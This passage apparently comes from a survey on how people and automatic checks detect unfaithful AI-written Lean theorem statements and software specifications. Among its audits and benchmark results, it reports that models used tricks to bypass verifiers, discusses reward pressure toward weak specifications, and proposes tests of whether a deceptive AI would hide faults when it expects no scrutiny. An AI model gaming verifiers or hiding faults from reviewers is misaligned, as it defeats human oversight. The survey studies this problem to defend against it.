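Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of this study in which people judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula, and again found signs that people had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. With only two possible answers and participants who had some training, overall accuracy was higher than in the capture-the-flag experiment.

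### Older experiments with Z

Z is a specification language based on logic and set theory. According to Siu and colleagues, experiments by Vinter and colleagues in the 1990s found that computer scientists trained in Z didn't always reason logically about specifications. They tended to treat a case as relevant because it shared words with a rule, even when the rule didn't apply to it. The computer scientists also showed a bias toward approval. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

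Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) reported better results from students taking a course on specification, who were correct 89 percent of the time on the meaning of symbols, 79 percent on logical implications and 63 percent on incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues point out that recognising symbols was the easiest part, and that students partway through such a course are unusually well prepared.

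Presentation can still affect comprehension. Razali, Snook and colleagues, in *Experimental Comparison of the Comprehensibility of a UML-based Formal Specification*, gave 41 students one specification written purely as text and another that combined formal text with UML, a standard diagram notation for software. The students completed comprehension tasks more efficiently with the combined version. This result is useful for designing a notation, but it can't be used to estimate how often readers would approve a faulty specification.

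### When a name contradicts its meaning

One of the problems Greenman and colleagues found came from a single word. In Electrum, the language the 57 students used, `after` means "in the next state" and applies to one formula. Some students used it as in English, to connect two events:

```
always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)
```

Electrum, an extension of Alloy, silently inserted an "and" before each `after`, so it accepted a formula that requires the light to be on and off at the same time. The course later renamed `after` to `next_state`, which seemed to help. Alloy's developers also agreed to restrict the automatic "and".

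In Vinter's experiments, when a specification referred to real-world things, participants applied everyday assumptions about those things. Naming a Lean structure `Ledger` might similarly mislead people into assuming properties that real ledgers have but the definition doesn't require.

Most research on names uses ordinary program code. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six short pieces of production code did. The code had either its original variable names or single letters in their place. For three of the six pieces, the original names made no significant difference. Avidan and Feitelson attribute this to poor and even misleading names. Some names were so misleading that a meaningless letter would have been better. With only nine participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect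 in either direction.

Arnaoudova and colleagues catalogued "linguistic antipatterns", which include names that conflict with what the code does. For example, a function called `isEmpty` might empty a list instead of checking whether it is empty. Fakhoury and colleagues later found that such names increase the mental effort of reading code. But a reader can work harder and still reach the right answer, so this finding doesn't show that the names left readers with false beliefs.

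Good names help people understand code. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve*, 88 Java developers searched short pieces of code and found mistakes in its meaning about 14 percent faster with descriptive names than with shorter, less descriptive ones. Names made no difference when they looked for syntax errors, which they could find without understanding the code. The benefit was clear only for more experienced developers, who are the people most likely to review a difficult specification. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt had 72 professional C# developers look for defects in code that used letters, abbreviations or whole words as names, and the shorter names slowed them down.

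These results bear on the proposal to replace an AI's names with numbered labels. The evidence that losing good names slows readers down is stronger than the evidence that bad names are worse than none, because it comes from many more people. But slower reading is acceptable if a misleading name would otherwise cause someone to accept a worthless theorem. Numbered labels therefore look sensible for a theorem with two or three short definitions and an untrusted author. With thirty definitions that refer to one another, the slowdown could be much greater than 14 percent, but none of these experiments measured it.

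### People reviewing Lean statements

A few recent studies have used Lean itself. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate university-level mathematics into Lean statements without proofs. Three people reviewed some of the translations. On a random sample of 59 outputs from one system, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of verdicts.

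Reviewers agreed less often on 69 harder cases, which an AI judge had already rejected. Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on only 70 to 75 percent of these. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.12 to 0.27. Kappa tends to be low when most cases have the same correct answer, and here a majority of reviewers considered 57 of the 69 translations unfaithful.

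One source statement was that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In simplified form, the AI's translation was:

```
theorem identity_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hG : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

The three reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. It looks almost word for word like the original, but it leaves out the requirement that the matrices be invertible, which the original takes for granted. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0 by convention, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity.

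Lean also confirmed two errors that most reviewers had missed. In one, the AI had dropped the hypothesis a ≤ b, and the statement is false without it.

Errors that make a statement false are less dangerous when someone insists on a checked proof, because no valid proof will exist. They can still do harm if the false statement is used as an assumption in a conditional theorem. Readers of a proved theorem most need to notice when it is true but too weak, and the study didn't test that separately.

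Even people who write Lean statements themselves can miss problems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed 50 statements, and later AI audits led them to correct their formalizations for 11 of the papers.

### Plain-language paraphrases

An AI could translate formal statements back into English for people who struggle to read Lean. The closest thing to a test of this is *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), which studied 23 university students, mostly undergraduates, writing proofs for a linear algebra course. None of them knew enough Lean to write such proofs in it. The system translated each step of a student's proof into Lean, tried to verify it, and displayed an English paraphrase of the Lean version. The AI that wrote the paraphrase saw only the Lean code and any error message, so it couldn't repeat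 the student's words.

The students judged whether each paraphrase matched what they had meant. They agreed with experts on 87 percent of the steps that the system had translated faithfully and 83 percent of those it hadn't. Sometimes the system had silently corrected a student's mistake, and the student discovered the mistake by noticing that the paraphrase was different.

These results are encouraging, but the students had written the original steps and knew what they meant. Someone reading a theorem that an AI proposed has no intended meaning of their own to compare it with. Also, only 40 of the more than 1,100 steps had unfaithful translations, and no comparison group worked without paraphrases.

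Guo and colleagues describe three cases in which students failed to notice an unfaithful translation. This usually happened when the system had proved the altered claim and marked the step green, because students paid more attention to steps with error messages. A checker's approval can thus distract people from the translation, which it can't check. *Semantic Commit* (2025) reports similar behaviour among people using an AI tool to revise specifications written in English. Most participants said they wouldn't trust an AI's changes without checking them, yet five skipped parts of the document that the tool hadn't flagged.

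Of the 23 students, 20 got no further information they needed from reading the Lean code. The other three learned something from comments the AI had written in the code. One of them discovered that a verified step held only because both sides reduced to 0 = 0. Stripping the comments would have removed that clue, although a hostile AI wouldn't have included it.

Other tools already offer paraphrases to reviewers. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean project for economics and computation, shows a paper's original statement, the Lean version and an AI's translation of the Lean back into mathematical English. This AI doesn't see the paper either. According to the project, the translation may help with checking accuracy.

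A paraphrase can be faithful and still hide the problem. The natural English version of the matrix theorem is "a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity", which is nearly identical to the original sentence. It would reassure a reviewer unless it also explained how Lean defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which studied another kind of AI explanation, also gives reason for caution. People chose an answer, then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the answers differed, participants with no experience of AI who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time if it was right and 73 percent if it was wrong. Those with experience switched 51 and 37 percent of the time. The explanations persuaded inexperienced users but barely helped them tell good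 advice from bad. The task didn't involve formal statements, and a paraphrase that only restates a theorem may be less persuasive than an argument for an answer.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a theorem statement deliberately chosen to mislead readers. A short literature search, aimed mainly at studies of people reviewing Lean or AI-written specifications, found no such experiment, though a more thorough search might. The evidence so far comes mostly from temporal logic, Z and program code, and mostly concerns accidental errors.

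A direct test could give readers three versions of the same theorem, all with valid proofs. One version would be faithful, and another would contain an error that an AI had made by accident. For the third, an AI would produce many faulty versions, and the experimenters would choose from those that fooled readers in a pilot study. A new group of readers would then judge all three. If they accepted the third version much more often than the second, studies of accidental errors would underestimate how often a deceptive AI could fool readers.

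The experimenters could also vary the names and the paraphrases. Each reader would see accurate names, misleading names, or numbered labels. Each would also get no paraphrase, one from an honest AI, or one from an AI instructed to hide the fault.

Asking people what a theorem implies would be better than asking "Is this statement correct?", because the second question would invite the bias toward approval. For the weakened version of Goldbach's conjecture that assumes n − 3 is prime, experimenters could ask whether the theorem guarantees that 12 is the sum of two primes. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid.

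The results would have to include how often readers reject faithful statements, since a reader who rejects everything is never fooled. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is a useful model. Its participants judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw an explanation supporting the answer, while others saw arguments for and against it. A paraphrase could likewise come with a note on how the theorem might be weaker than its name suggests.

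Such an experiment would need about 80 readers per condition, each judging one theorem, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if 20 percent of readers were fooled in one condition and 40 percent in the other. Finding that many people who are fluent in Lean might be the hardest part.

Some people could avoid reading the formal text altogether. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a system that asks users to label examples of behaviour as acceptable or not, then discards every formula that conflicts with their labels. Its illustration uses a simulated user, so it doesn't show how well real people would do. If an untrusted AI chose the examples, it could leave out the ones that would expose a fault.

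Testing whether a selection of true theorems can influence a reader would require a different measure, because the reader may understand every theorem perfectly. Experimenters could reuse the example of the engineer choosing between two scheduling programs, each better than the other on three of six properties. One group would see the three theorems that favour program A, and another would see three theorems picked at random. Both groups would then choose a program and estimate how the two compare on the properties they hadn't seen. The difference between the groups' answers would measure how much the selection had influenced the first group.

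## Audits of formalized theorems and software specifications

The experiments in the previous section tested how well readers judge a formal statement. Audits measure how often experts find errors when they recheck statements already in use.

### Competition problems in Lean

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems from mathematics competitions and textbooks, each in English and in Lean. People wrote the Lean statements by hand, and developers have measured their provers on them for years. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all of them against the English versions and the original competitions. About 40 percent of the Lean statements contained an error, and 16 were impossible to prove.

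Most of the faults made a problem easier. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 statements as simplified and another 81 as excessively simplified. The usual causes were a missing part of the question, a weaker goal, an extra assumption or the wrong type of number. For example, Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal. The Lean statement left out the question of when they are equal. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved this shorter version but failed when the missing part was restored.

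The 40 percent figure overstates how many of these statements would mislead a reader, because the audit was also meant to restore each problem's original difficulty. One problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The old Lean statement described the points by four numbers, while the new one uses sets of points in the plane. The audit counts the old version as excessively simplified because it spares a prover some work, but it still gave readers the right distance.

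Corrections can also be wrong. One corrected problem in the paper has 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5 among its English choices, but its Lean statement offers 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The right answer, 2, is on both lists, so a prover can still prove the Lean statement without revealing the mismatch.

### Statements that AI systems translated

The same Lean experts read translations of the miniF2F problems by two specialized AI systems, Herald and Kimina. Each system had up to 128 tries per problem, and the experts judged the first try that compiled. Herald succeeded on 63 percent of the 244 test problems and Kimina on 91 percent. On a version whose English followed the competition wording more closely, Kimina's figure fell to 75 percent. Wrong, missing or incomplete parts accounted for 57 percent of Kimina's failures on the original version, and another 29 percent never compiled.

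*FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used more filters before expert review. AI systems translated problems that ranged from school olympiads to undergraduate courses. A translation reached the experts only if it compiled, several other AI models all judged that it matched the English, and a prover failed to prove its negation. Twelve people at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists then spent 22 days reviewing these translations and rejected 28 percent of them. The rest became a benchmark of 5,560 statements.

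Results also depend heavily on the problems. For *MathForm* (2026), which introduces another translation system, two experts judged one randomly chosen translation per problem from each of four systems. By the stricter of two scores, the best system passed on 77 percent of one set of algebra problems and 42 percent of a harder set. The weakest system passed on 36 percent of the first set and 12 percent of the harder one.

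### Aristotle on Pólya and Szegő

Aristotle, the prover that proved the flawed statement of Erdős problem 124, can also translate a problem into Lean before proving it. In *From 67% to 97%*, Igor Rivin, posting as igorrivin (2026), tested it on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. He reports that Lean accepted a complete proof for 97.6 percent of them, but that only 67.3 percent of the formalizations were correct.

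In whole numbers, that is about 803 accepted proofs and 554 correct formalizations. Even if Aristotle proved every correct formalization, about 249 of the accepted proofs (31 percent) were for statements that didn't match the original problem.

Rivin gives three examples. One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any positive whole number in exactly one way, if both pans may hold weights. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the claim that there is only one. In the other two examples, it proved some helper lemmas but never stated the main theorem. A reader would probably notice that omission. The weights result is more misleading because it includes a theorem that looks like an answer.

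The note is self-published, and Rivin doesn't say whether people or AI models judged the formalizations. He also uses the note to promote his own translation service, for which he reports a score of 97.4 percent. If the models behind that service also did the judging, its score would partly measure their agreement with themselves. He has posted the problems and evaluations online, so an independent group could repeat the judging. Until one does, the 67.3 percent figure is plausible but not well established.

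### Research problems

The contributors to *Formal Conjectures* wrote their early statements by hand, and most now use AI tools. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every submission. The project has nevertheless had to correct 291 statements:

| Source of the error | Corrections |
|---|---|
| The Lean text misrepresented the English, for example by dropping a hypothesis | 140 |
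| The author misunderstood how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 |
| The English relied on an unstated convention | 23 |
| The problem had changed as people repeated it in print | 15 |
| The author misjudged how Lean reads a piece of syntax | 9 |
| The original problem contained a mathematical mistake | 1 |

The second row includes a definition that required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are all 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition.

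The 291 corrections include only mistakes that somebody noticed, so they don't give an error rate. A random sample is more useful for that. The project drew 100 statements at random from those not labelled as open problems, and later reviewed them using repository corrections, manual checks and AI assistance. At least 14 were unfaithful. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

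In a sample of 100 statements, an observed error rate of 14 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 22 percent. Half of the sample consisted of easier supporting statements, such as simple tests of definitions. If all 14 errors were among the 50 research results, the error rate for those results would be 28 percent.

Automated provers find many of the errors. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and its successes, when people inspect them, mostly turn out to involve misformalized statements. A draft of Erdős problem 918, about coloring infinite graphs, required that certain subgraphs need exactly a given infinite number of colors, but the intended condition was "at most" that number. AlphaProof found a trivial solution to one version of the problem. Such discoveries sometimes improve the source as well. Repeated attempts to formalize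 Erdős problem 978 led to extra hypotheses in the English statement.

The project set aside 100 open problems as a fixed test, and 17 now count as solved, 13 of them with a formal proof. People inspect every claimed solution of an open problem because a proof may settle only a faulty formal version of it.

### Specifications for software

Researchers studied bugs in verified software well before AI systems wrote specifications. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three such systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Most of the bugs were at the interface between verified and unverified code, but a few were in the specifications.

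Newer benchmarks ask AI models to write the specification too. For *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 189 programming tasks in Lean, with reference specifications that people had checked. They call a specification *sound* if every program that meets it is correct, and *complete* if every correct program meets it. An unsound specification is more dangerous than an incomplete one because a wrong program can meet it.

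Suppose a program should delete the item at position k of a list, counting from 0. The specification should cover every k below the list's length. If it covers only k below the length minus 1, a program that mishandles the last item still passes.

The best model in these tests, OpenAI's o3, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3 percent of the tasks on its first try. An automatic evaluator compared each specification with the reference by trying to prove that they agreed, and used test cases when it couldn't.

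*CLEVER* (2025) applies a stricter standard to 161 tasks. The model must prove its specification equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference, so a faulty reference makes the score meaningless. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on every task and asked them to report any errors. The final list, based on the runs of the strongest agent, Claude Code, contained 80 faulty references. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings. Earlier automatic testing by another group had flagged only 18 tasks.

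Of the 80 faults, 48 were slips in writing Lean. The most common, in 15 tasks, was "and" in place of "if … then". For example, the requirement "if the list isn't empty, the program returns its largest element" becomes "the list isn't empty, and the program returns its largest element". No program can meet that when the input is an empty list. The faulty definition of `InfinitelyMany` discussed earlier contained the reverse slip. Another 12 tasks had errors in how Lean grouped the parts of a formula. Among the faults that weren't slips in Lean, the most common was misinterpreting the English, in 21 tasks.

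The requirement to prove equivalence has a gap of its own. The theorem has this form:

```
∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)
```

An equivalence theorem is the claim that a program f meets specification P on all inputs exactly when it meets specification Q on all inputs. If no program can meet P and none can meet Q, both sides are false for every f, so the theorem holds even if P and Q have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalence theorems that hold for this reason.

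Claude's specifications seem to have been much better than the human references. Claude found errors in 10 of its 161 first attempts, and in only 2 after it received more guidance. Sosso and colleagues inspected these verdicts, but CLEVER's creators confirmed only the faults in their own benchmark. The comparison therefore depends largely on Claude's judgment of its own work.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests models that receive a finished specification and write only the program and the proof. The risk comes from the 12,504 specifications, because AI systems translated many of them between Lean and two other verification languages, Dafny and Verus, or wrote them from English descriptions. When the researchers read a random sample of the translations, they found a handful that a trivial program could meet, either because the translation had lost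 a condition or because the human author had never included it.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

| Audit | Who wrote the statements | Who or what judged them | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (Ospanov and colleagues) | People | Lean experts | About 40% |
| FormalMATH (Yu and colleagues) | AI systems, after automatic filters | Twelve experts | 28% |
| Harder algebra problems (*MathForm*) | The best of four AI systems | Two experts | 58% |
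| Pólya–Szegő (igorrivin) | Aristotle | Not stated | 33% |
| Statements not labelled open (*Formal Conjectures*) | People, some with AI tools | The project, with AI help | At least 14% |
| VERINA (Ye and colleagues) | o3 | Automatic proofs and tests | 48% |
| CLEVER references (Sosso and colleagues) | People | AI agents, then CLEVER's creators | 50% |

The figures in the last column can't be averaged into a meaningful error rate for formal statements, because each audit counted different things as wrong. The miniF2F figure includes versions that were merely easier to prove. The VERINA figure includes specifications that reject some correct programs, which is a nuisance but doesn't let a wrong program through.

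The rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. FormalMATH's experts rejected 28 percent of the translations they read, but 78 percent of the original translations failed at some stage before the finished benchmark. The 78 percent isn't an error rate, because the AI judges had to agree unanimously to accept a translation and probably threw out many good ones.

The totals also don't show how many errors could mislead someone who insists on a checked proof. In the Formal Conjectures sample, 14 statements were unfaithful, but only 3 were too weak. Those 3 make up 3 percent of the sample, and given its size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 percent.

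### What a prover does to the error rate

A reader who sees only proved statements sees a biased sample, because a prover succeeds more often on some kinds of faulty statement than on others. In an example with invented numbers, an AI translates 1,000 problems into Lean. It gets 800 right and errs equally in both directions, making 100 too weak and 100 impossible to prove. If the problems are textbook exercises, the prover succeeds on 75 percent of the faithful statements and 90 percent of the weak ones. If they are open research problems, it succeeds on 1 percent of the faithful statements and 40 percent of the weak ones.

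| | Written | Proved, if exercises | Proved, if open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 800 | 600 | 8 |
| Too weak | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Impossible to prove | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 48 |
| Share unfaithful | 20% | 13% | 83% |

With the exercises, checking proofs lowers the error rate from 20 to 13 percent, because impossible statements can't be proved. But weak statements, the ones that can mislead, rise from 10 percent of what the AI wrote to 13 percent of what it proved. With the open problems, they make up 83 percent of the proofs. The translator was equally good in both cases, but proofs of faithful statements are rare when the problems are hard, so nearly any success is more likely to come from a mistake. This is consistent with what people find when they inspect AlphaProof's successes.

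The miniF2F audit shows part of this effect in real data, because the same provers tried the statements before and after correction. Goedel-V2 proved 73 of the 81 excessively simplified statements in their original form and 55 once they were corrected. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, proved 47 before correction and 17 after.

Even so, simplified statements of both kinds were only slightly over-represented among Goedel-V2's proofs, making up 35 percent of miniF2F and 37 percent of the statements it proved. Goedel-V2 proved 83 percent of miniF2F, so the simplified share of its proofs could not have been much higher. The simplified problems also seem to have been somewhat harder than the rest originally, so simplifying them partly brought them down to average difficulty.

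CLEVER resembles the exercises in the invented example. Half of its tasks had faulty components, mostly reference specifications. Claude produced verified programs for 104 tasks, 34 of which were faulty. Requiring a proof therefore reduced the faulty share from 50 to 33 percent, but a user who trusted the verifier could still have relied on a flawed specification. For the other two agents, the faulty share was close to 31 percent. Agents more often produced verified programs for faulty specifications when the fault made the specification weaker.

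### When passing the verifier earns a reward

Selection becomes stronger when a system can change the statement and try again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a problem is too hard for a prover, but one translation in ten is accidentally weak enough to prove. If the system makes 20 independent translations and keeps any that it can prove, its chance of producing a "solution" is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A developer who then trains the system on its successes teaches it to write more weak translations.

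Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) built *AlphaVerus*, a system that translates verified programs from Dafny into Verus and uses its successful translations as examples for later ones. A weak specification in one translation could therefore lead to weak specifications in later ones. To guard against this, they had a model try to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, such as one that always returns an empty list, among other checks. If the verifier accepted the trivial program, they discarded the specification.

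More recent projects have needed similar precautions. On most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave models up to five tries and returned the error messages after each failure. They had to screen the answers for tricks that bypass the verifier, and they discovered some of these tricks only when models used them. For translated specifications, they also used an AI judge to catch cases where `ensures true`, a condition that every program meets, had replaced a real requirement.

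In VERINA's full task, a model writes a specification, a program and a proof. If the proof only had to show that the program meets the model's own specification, the model could define a correct result as whatever its program returns. Ye and colleagues therefore require a proof that the program meets a reference specification. In a separate test, they gave models a correct program and asked for a specification. The models could easily have copied the program into the specification, but the researchers found no sign that any did. They suggest that the prompts and ordinary programming practice discouraged it. Because the test didn't reward copying, we can't infer from it what a model would do after long training on a verifier's verdicts.

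Giving a system a way to report a bad specification may reduce the pressure to exploit one. In the CLEVER audit, agents could declare a task impossible instead of submitting a proof. Claude did this 48 times while trying to verify programs, and 42 times it gave a faulty specification as the reason. All 42 reports concerned tasks that the final audit also listed as faulty. But this option mainly helps with specifications that no program can meet, because a weak specification doesn't stop the agent from finishing and so gives it no reason to report a problem.

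None of these cases demonstrates an intent to mislead. If nearly all of an AI's faulty theorems were too weak, the prover's filtering could be the cause. In the invented example, the translator wrote statements that were too weak and too strong equally often, and the prover removed the ones that were too strong. To learn whether a translator is biased, we have to examine its statements before a prover filters them.

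The CLEVER audit includes a small sample of cases where a model's specification differed from the reference but both were reasonable readings of the English. On the first run, Claude's version was stronger than the reference in 15 cases and weaker in 1, while GPT-5.4's was stronger in 4 and weaker in 12. Sosso and colleagues attribute the difference partly to each system's style of writing specifications. GPT-5.4's tendency to write weaker versions could come from a habit of leaving unusual inputs unconstrained, and the audit provides no evidence that this tendency is related to what a reader would notice.

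To test intent directly, researchers would have to vary how much scrutiny the system expects. They could tell it either that an expert will check every definition or that nobody will read past the theorem's name, while keeping the problems and the reward the same. If only the second message made weak statements more common, or shifted the weaknesses into the definitions, search alone wouldn't explain the change.

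## Tests of automatic checks that a statement says what was meant

AI systems can translate mathematics into Lean much faster than experts can review the translations, so developers want a program to do the reviewing. Such a program needs a criterion for when a Lean statement means the same as the original text. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) includes this criterion in its definition of autoformalization and explains that it is hard to specify because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. Existing checks therefore test something easier, such as whether Lean can prove the statement or whether an AI model rates it as matching the English.

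### Checks on the formal statement alone

Type checking is the simplest automatic check. Lean checks that each expression has a type that fits where it is used, so it rejects a statement that applies `Nat.Prime` to a real number. Every faulty theorem discussed so far passes this check.

A program can also run a prover on the statement's negation, as the FormalMATH team did before its expert review, or apply the earlier test for vacuous statements. If the statement already has a checked proof, the negation test can't help, since a false statement has no proof, but the vacuity test still can.

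Mohammad and Sheikh compared several checks on theorems from six areas of Mathlib. They damaged many of the Lean statements using fixed rules, for example by swapping two quantifiers or deleting a hypothesis. The table shows how many damaged statements each check caught while wrongly flagging 2 to 3 percent of the correct ones.

| Check | All faults | Swapped quantifiers | Missing hypotheses | Wrong types |
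|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type checking | 11% | 7% | 5% | 31% |
| No proof found in the time allowed | 41% | 46% | 62% | 18% |
| Translation back into English | 59% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| AI judge | 63% | 74% | 67% | 42% |
| Probing consequences | 90% | 94% | 93% | 66% |

The second row does not help a reader who insists on a proof, because it counts only statements that the prover failed to prove. The prover proved the other 59 percent of the damaged statements.

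These figures come from a workshop paper with several inconsistencies. The abstract attributes the 41 percent to type checking, but the paper defines its kinds of damage as ones that leave a statement well typed, so type checking should have caught nothing. The abstract also gives the size of the benchmark as 2,183 pairs, but the breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132.

### Comparing the statement with the English

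In back-translation, one AI model turns the Lean statement into English, and a program or another model compares the result with the source. The first model may misread the Lean, or give a natural paraphrase that hides the fault, as with the theorem about matrices and their inverses. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes a similar objection to translating Lean proofs back into English. Somebody still has to establish that the new translation is faithful, as with the original translation into Lean.

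An AI judge reads the English and the Lean together and decides whether they match, without the extra translation. On 384 statements that an AI had translated, Mohammad and Sheikh measured a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.58 between an AI judge and human experts, compared with 0.81 between two experts.

In spring 2026, Meta announced a much larger project that had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community soon disputed the claim, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. Meta had reported formalizing 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. These criticisms come from an online discussion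 rather than a systematic audit, but they concern errors that the AI judges had missed.

Judges often make mistakes because a statement's meaning depends on earlier pages. Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook uses **F** for either the real or the complex numbers. One widely used benchmark's translation of a theorem from the book covered only the complex numbers, and experts corrected it when they later revised the benchmark. A judge given only the theorem can't tell that the real case is missing.

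*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithAlign, a benchmark that tests whether models can find such faults. It contains 460 statements with their surrounding definitions and assumptions. Four experts spent about eight person-months linking phrases in the English to phrases in the Lean, and labelled each of the 4,982 links faithful or unfaithful. A model must also link the phrases and label the links, so it gets no credit for merely guessing that a statement contains a fault.

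GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models at finding defects, with an F1 score of 47.8 percent. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of reported defects that are real, and here it also gives partial credit for imprecise locations. Astra found every defect in 34.3 percent of the faulty statements, but in only 4.5 percent of those with two or more defects. By subtraction, it found the defect in about 71 percent of the statements with one. Defects that involved the context were harder, and Astra failed to link 68.6 percent of them.

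The scoring is strict, and people don't agree perfectly on such links either. When a second annotator revised the annotations, the new versions overlapped with the first ones by 81.9 percent. The low scores therefore don't mean that Astra would get half of its overall verdicts wrong.

In another test, Feng and colleagues withheld the English context and the unstated assumptions. For 85 of 146 statements, the remaining text was not enough to determine whether the translation was faithful. The best model identified only 24 of these 85 cases (28.2 percent). In most of the others, models still gave a definite verdict.

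### Why any two theorems are equivalent

If people have already written a correct Lean version of a theorem, a program can compare an AI's version with this reference. Two correct versions may look quite different, so the obvious test is whether a prover can derive each from the other. When both statements are theorems, this test accepts every pair. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational":

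```
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

Each `_` stands for an assumption that the proof does not use. The first half assumes that 5 is prime and cites the library's proof that √2 is irrational. The second half assumes that √2 is irrational and proves that 5 is prime.

The same trick works for any two theorems P and Q. A proof of Q is still valid with P as an extra assumption, so "if P, then Q" holds, and "if Q, then P" holds for the same reason. In this sense Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. Any two statements that can be disproved in the theory are also equivalent. With a perfect prover, the test would therefore count any two theorems as equivalent, whether or not they have the same content.

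Better provers therefore make the test worse. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove each statement from the other in 104 pairs that they had judged non-equivalent. Using two prompts that asked only for proofs that Lean accepts, it succeeded on 43 pairs with one prompt and 45 with the other.

The test is more informative when nobody can prove either statement. If a prover derives two versions of an open conjecture from each other, it presumably isn't proving them separately. The test also works for definitions, as in the earlier comparison of `InfinitelyMany` with Mathlib's `Set.Infinite`, because a proof that they agree for every property has to connect the two.

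Someone who has a trusted reference and a proof of the AI's version can avoid the problem if they can also prove that the AI's version implies the reference. The two proofs together prove the reference, so the reader can ignore the AI's wording. Equivalence tests are needed mainly for scoring and training translation systems, where developers want to know whether the translation itself is right.

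### Restricting the proof

Liu and colleagues tried to rescue the test in 2025 with a method called BEq. They started from definitional equality, which holds when Lean can turn one statement into another just by computing and unfolding definitions. By that standard 1 + 1 = 2 matches 2 = 2, but merely swapping x and y in x + y = z produces a statement that doesn't match, so many correct translations would fail. BEq allows more, but not every proof. As Li and colleagues describe it, BEq tests each direction as follows:

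1. It gives Lean the other statement as a theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. It runs `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the available assumptions for a result that finishes the proof.
3. If that fails, it asks a language model for a proof that uses only eleven permitted commands.
4. It accepts the proof only if the text mentions the other statement by name.

The pair passes if both directions succeed. The restrictions make it harder to prove the two statements separately, but they also block many valid proofs of equivalence. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports that BEq was right about 98 percent of the pairs it accepted on miniF2F and 100 percent on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. But it recognised only 47 percent of the correct translations on miniF2F and 16 percent (8 of 49) on ProofNet. A developer who used BEq to measure a translation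 system would badly underestimate the system's accuracy.

A later version, BEq+, replaces the language model with fixed proof strategies. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports that library search alone recognised 30.9 percent of correct translations, and that adding these strategies raised the share to 48.3 percent. The paper still describes manual evaluation by qualified people as the most reliable method.

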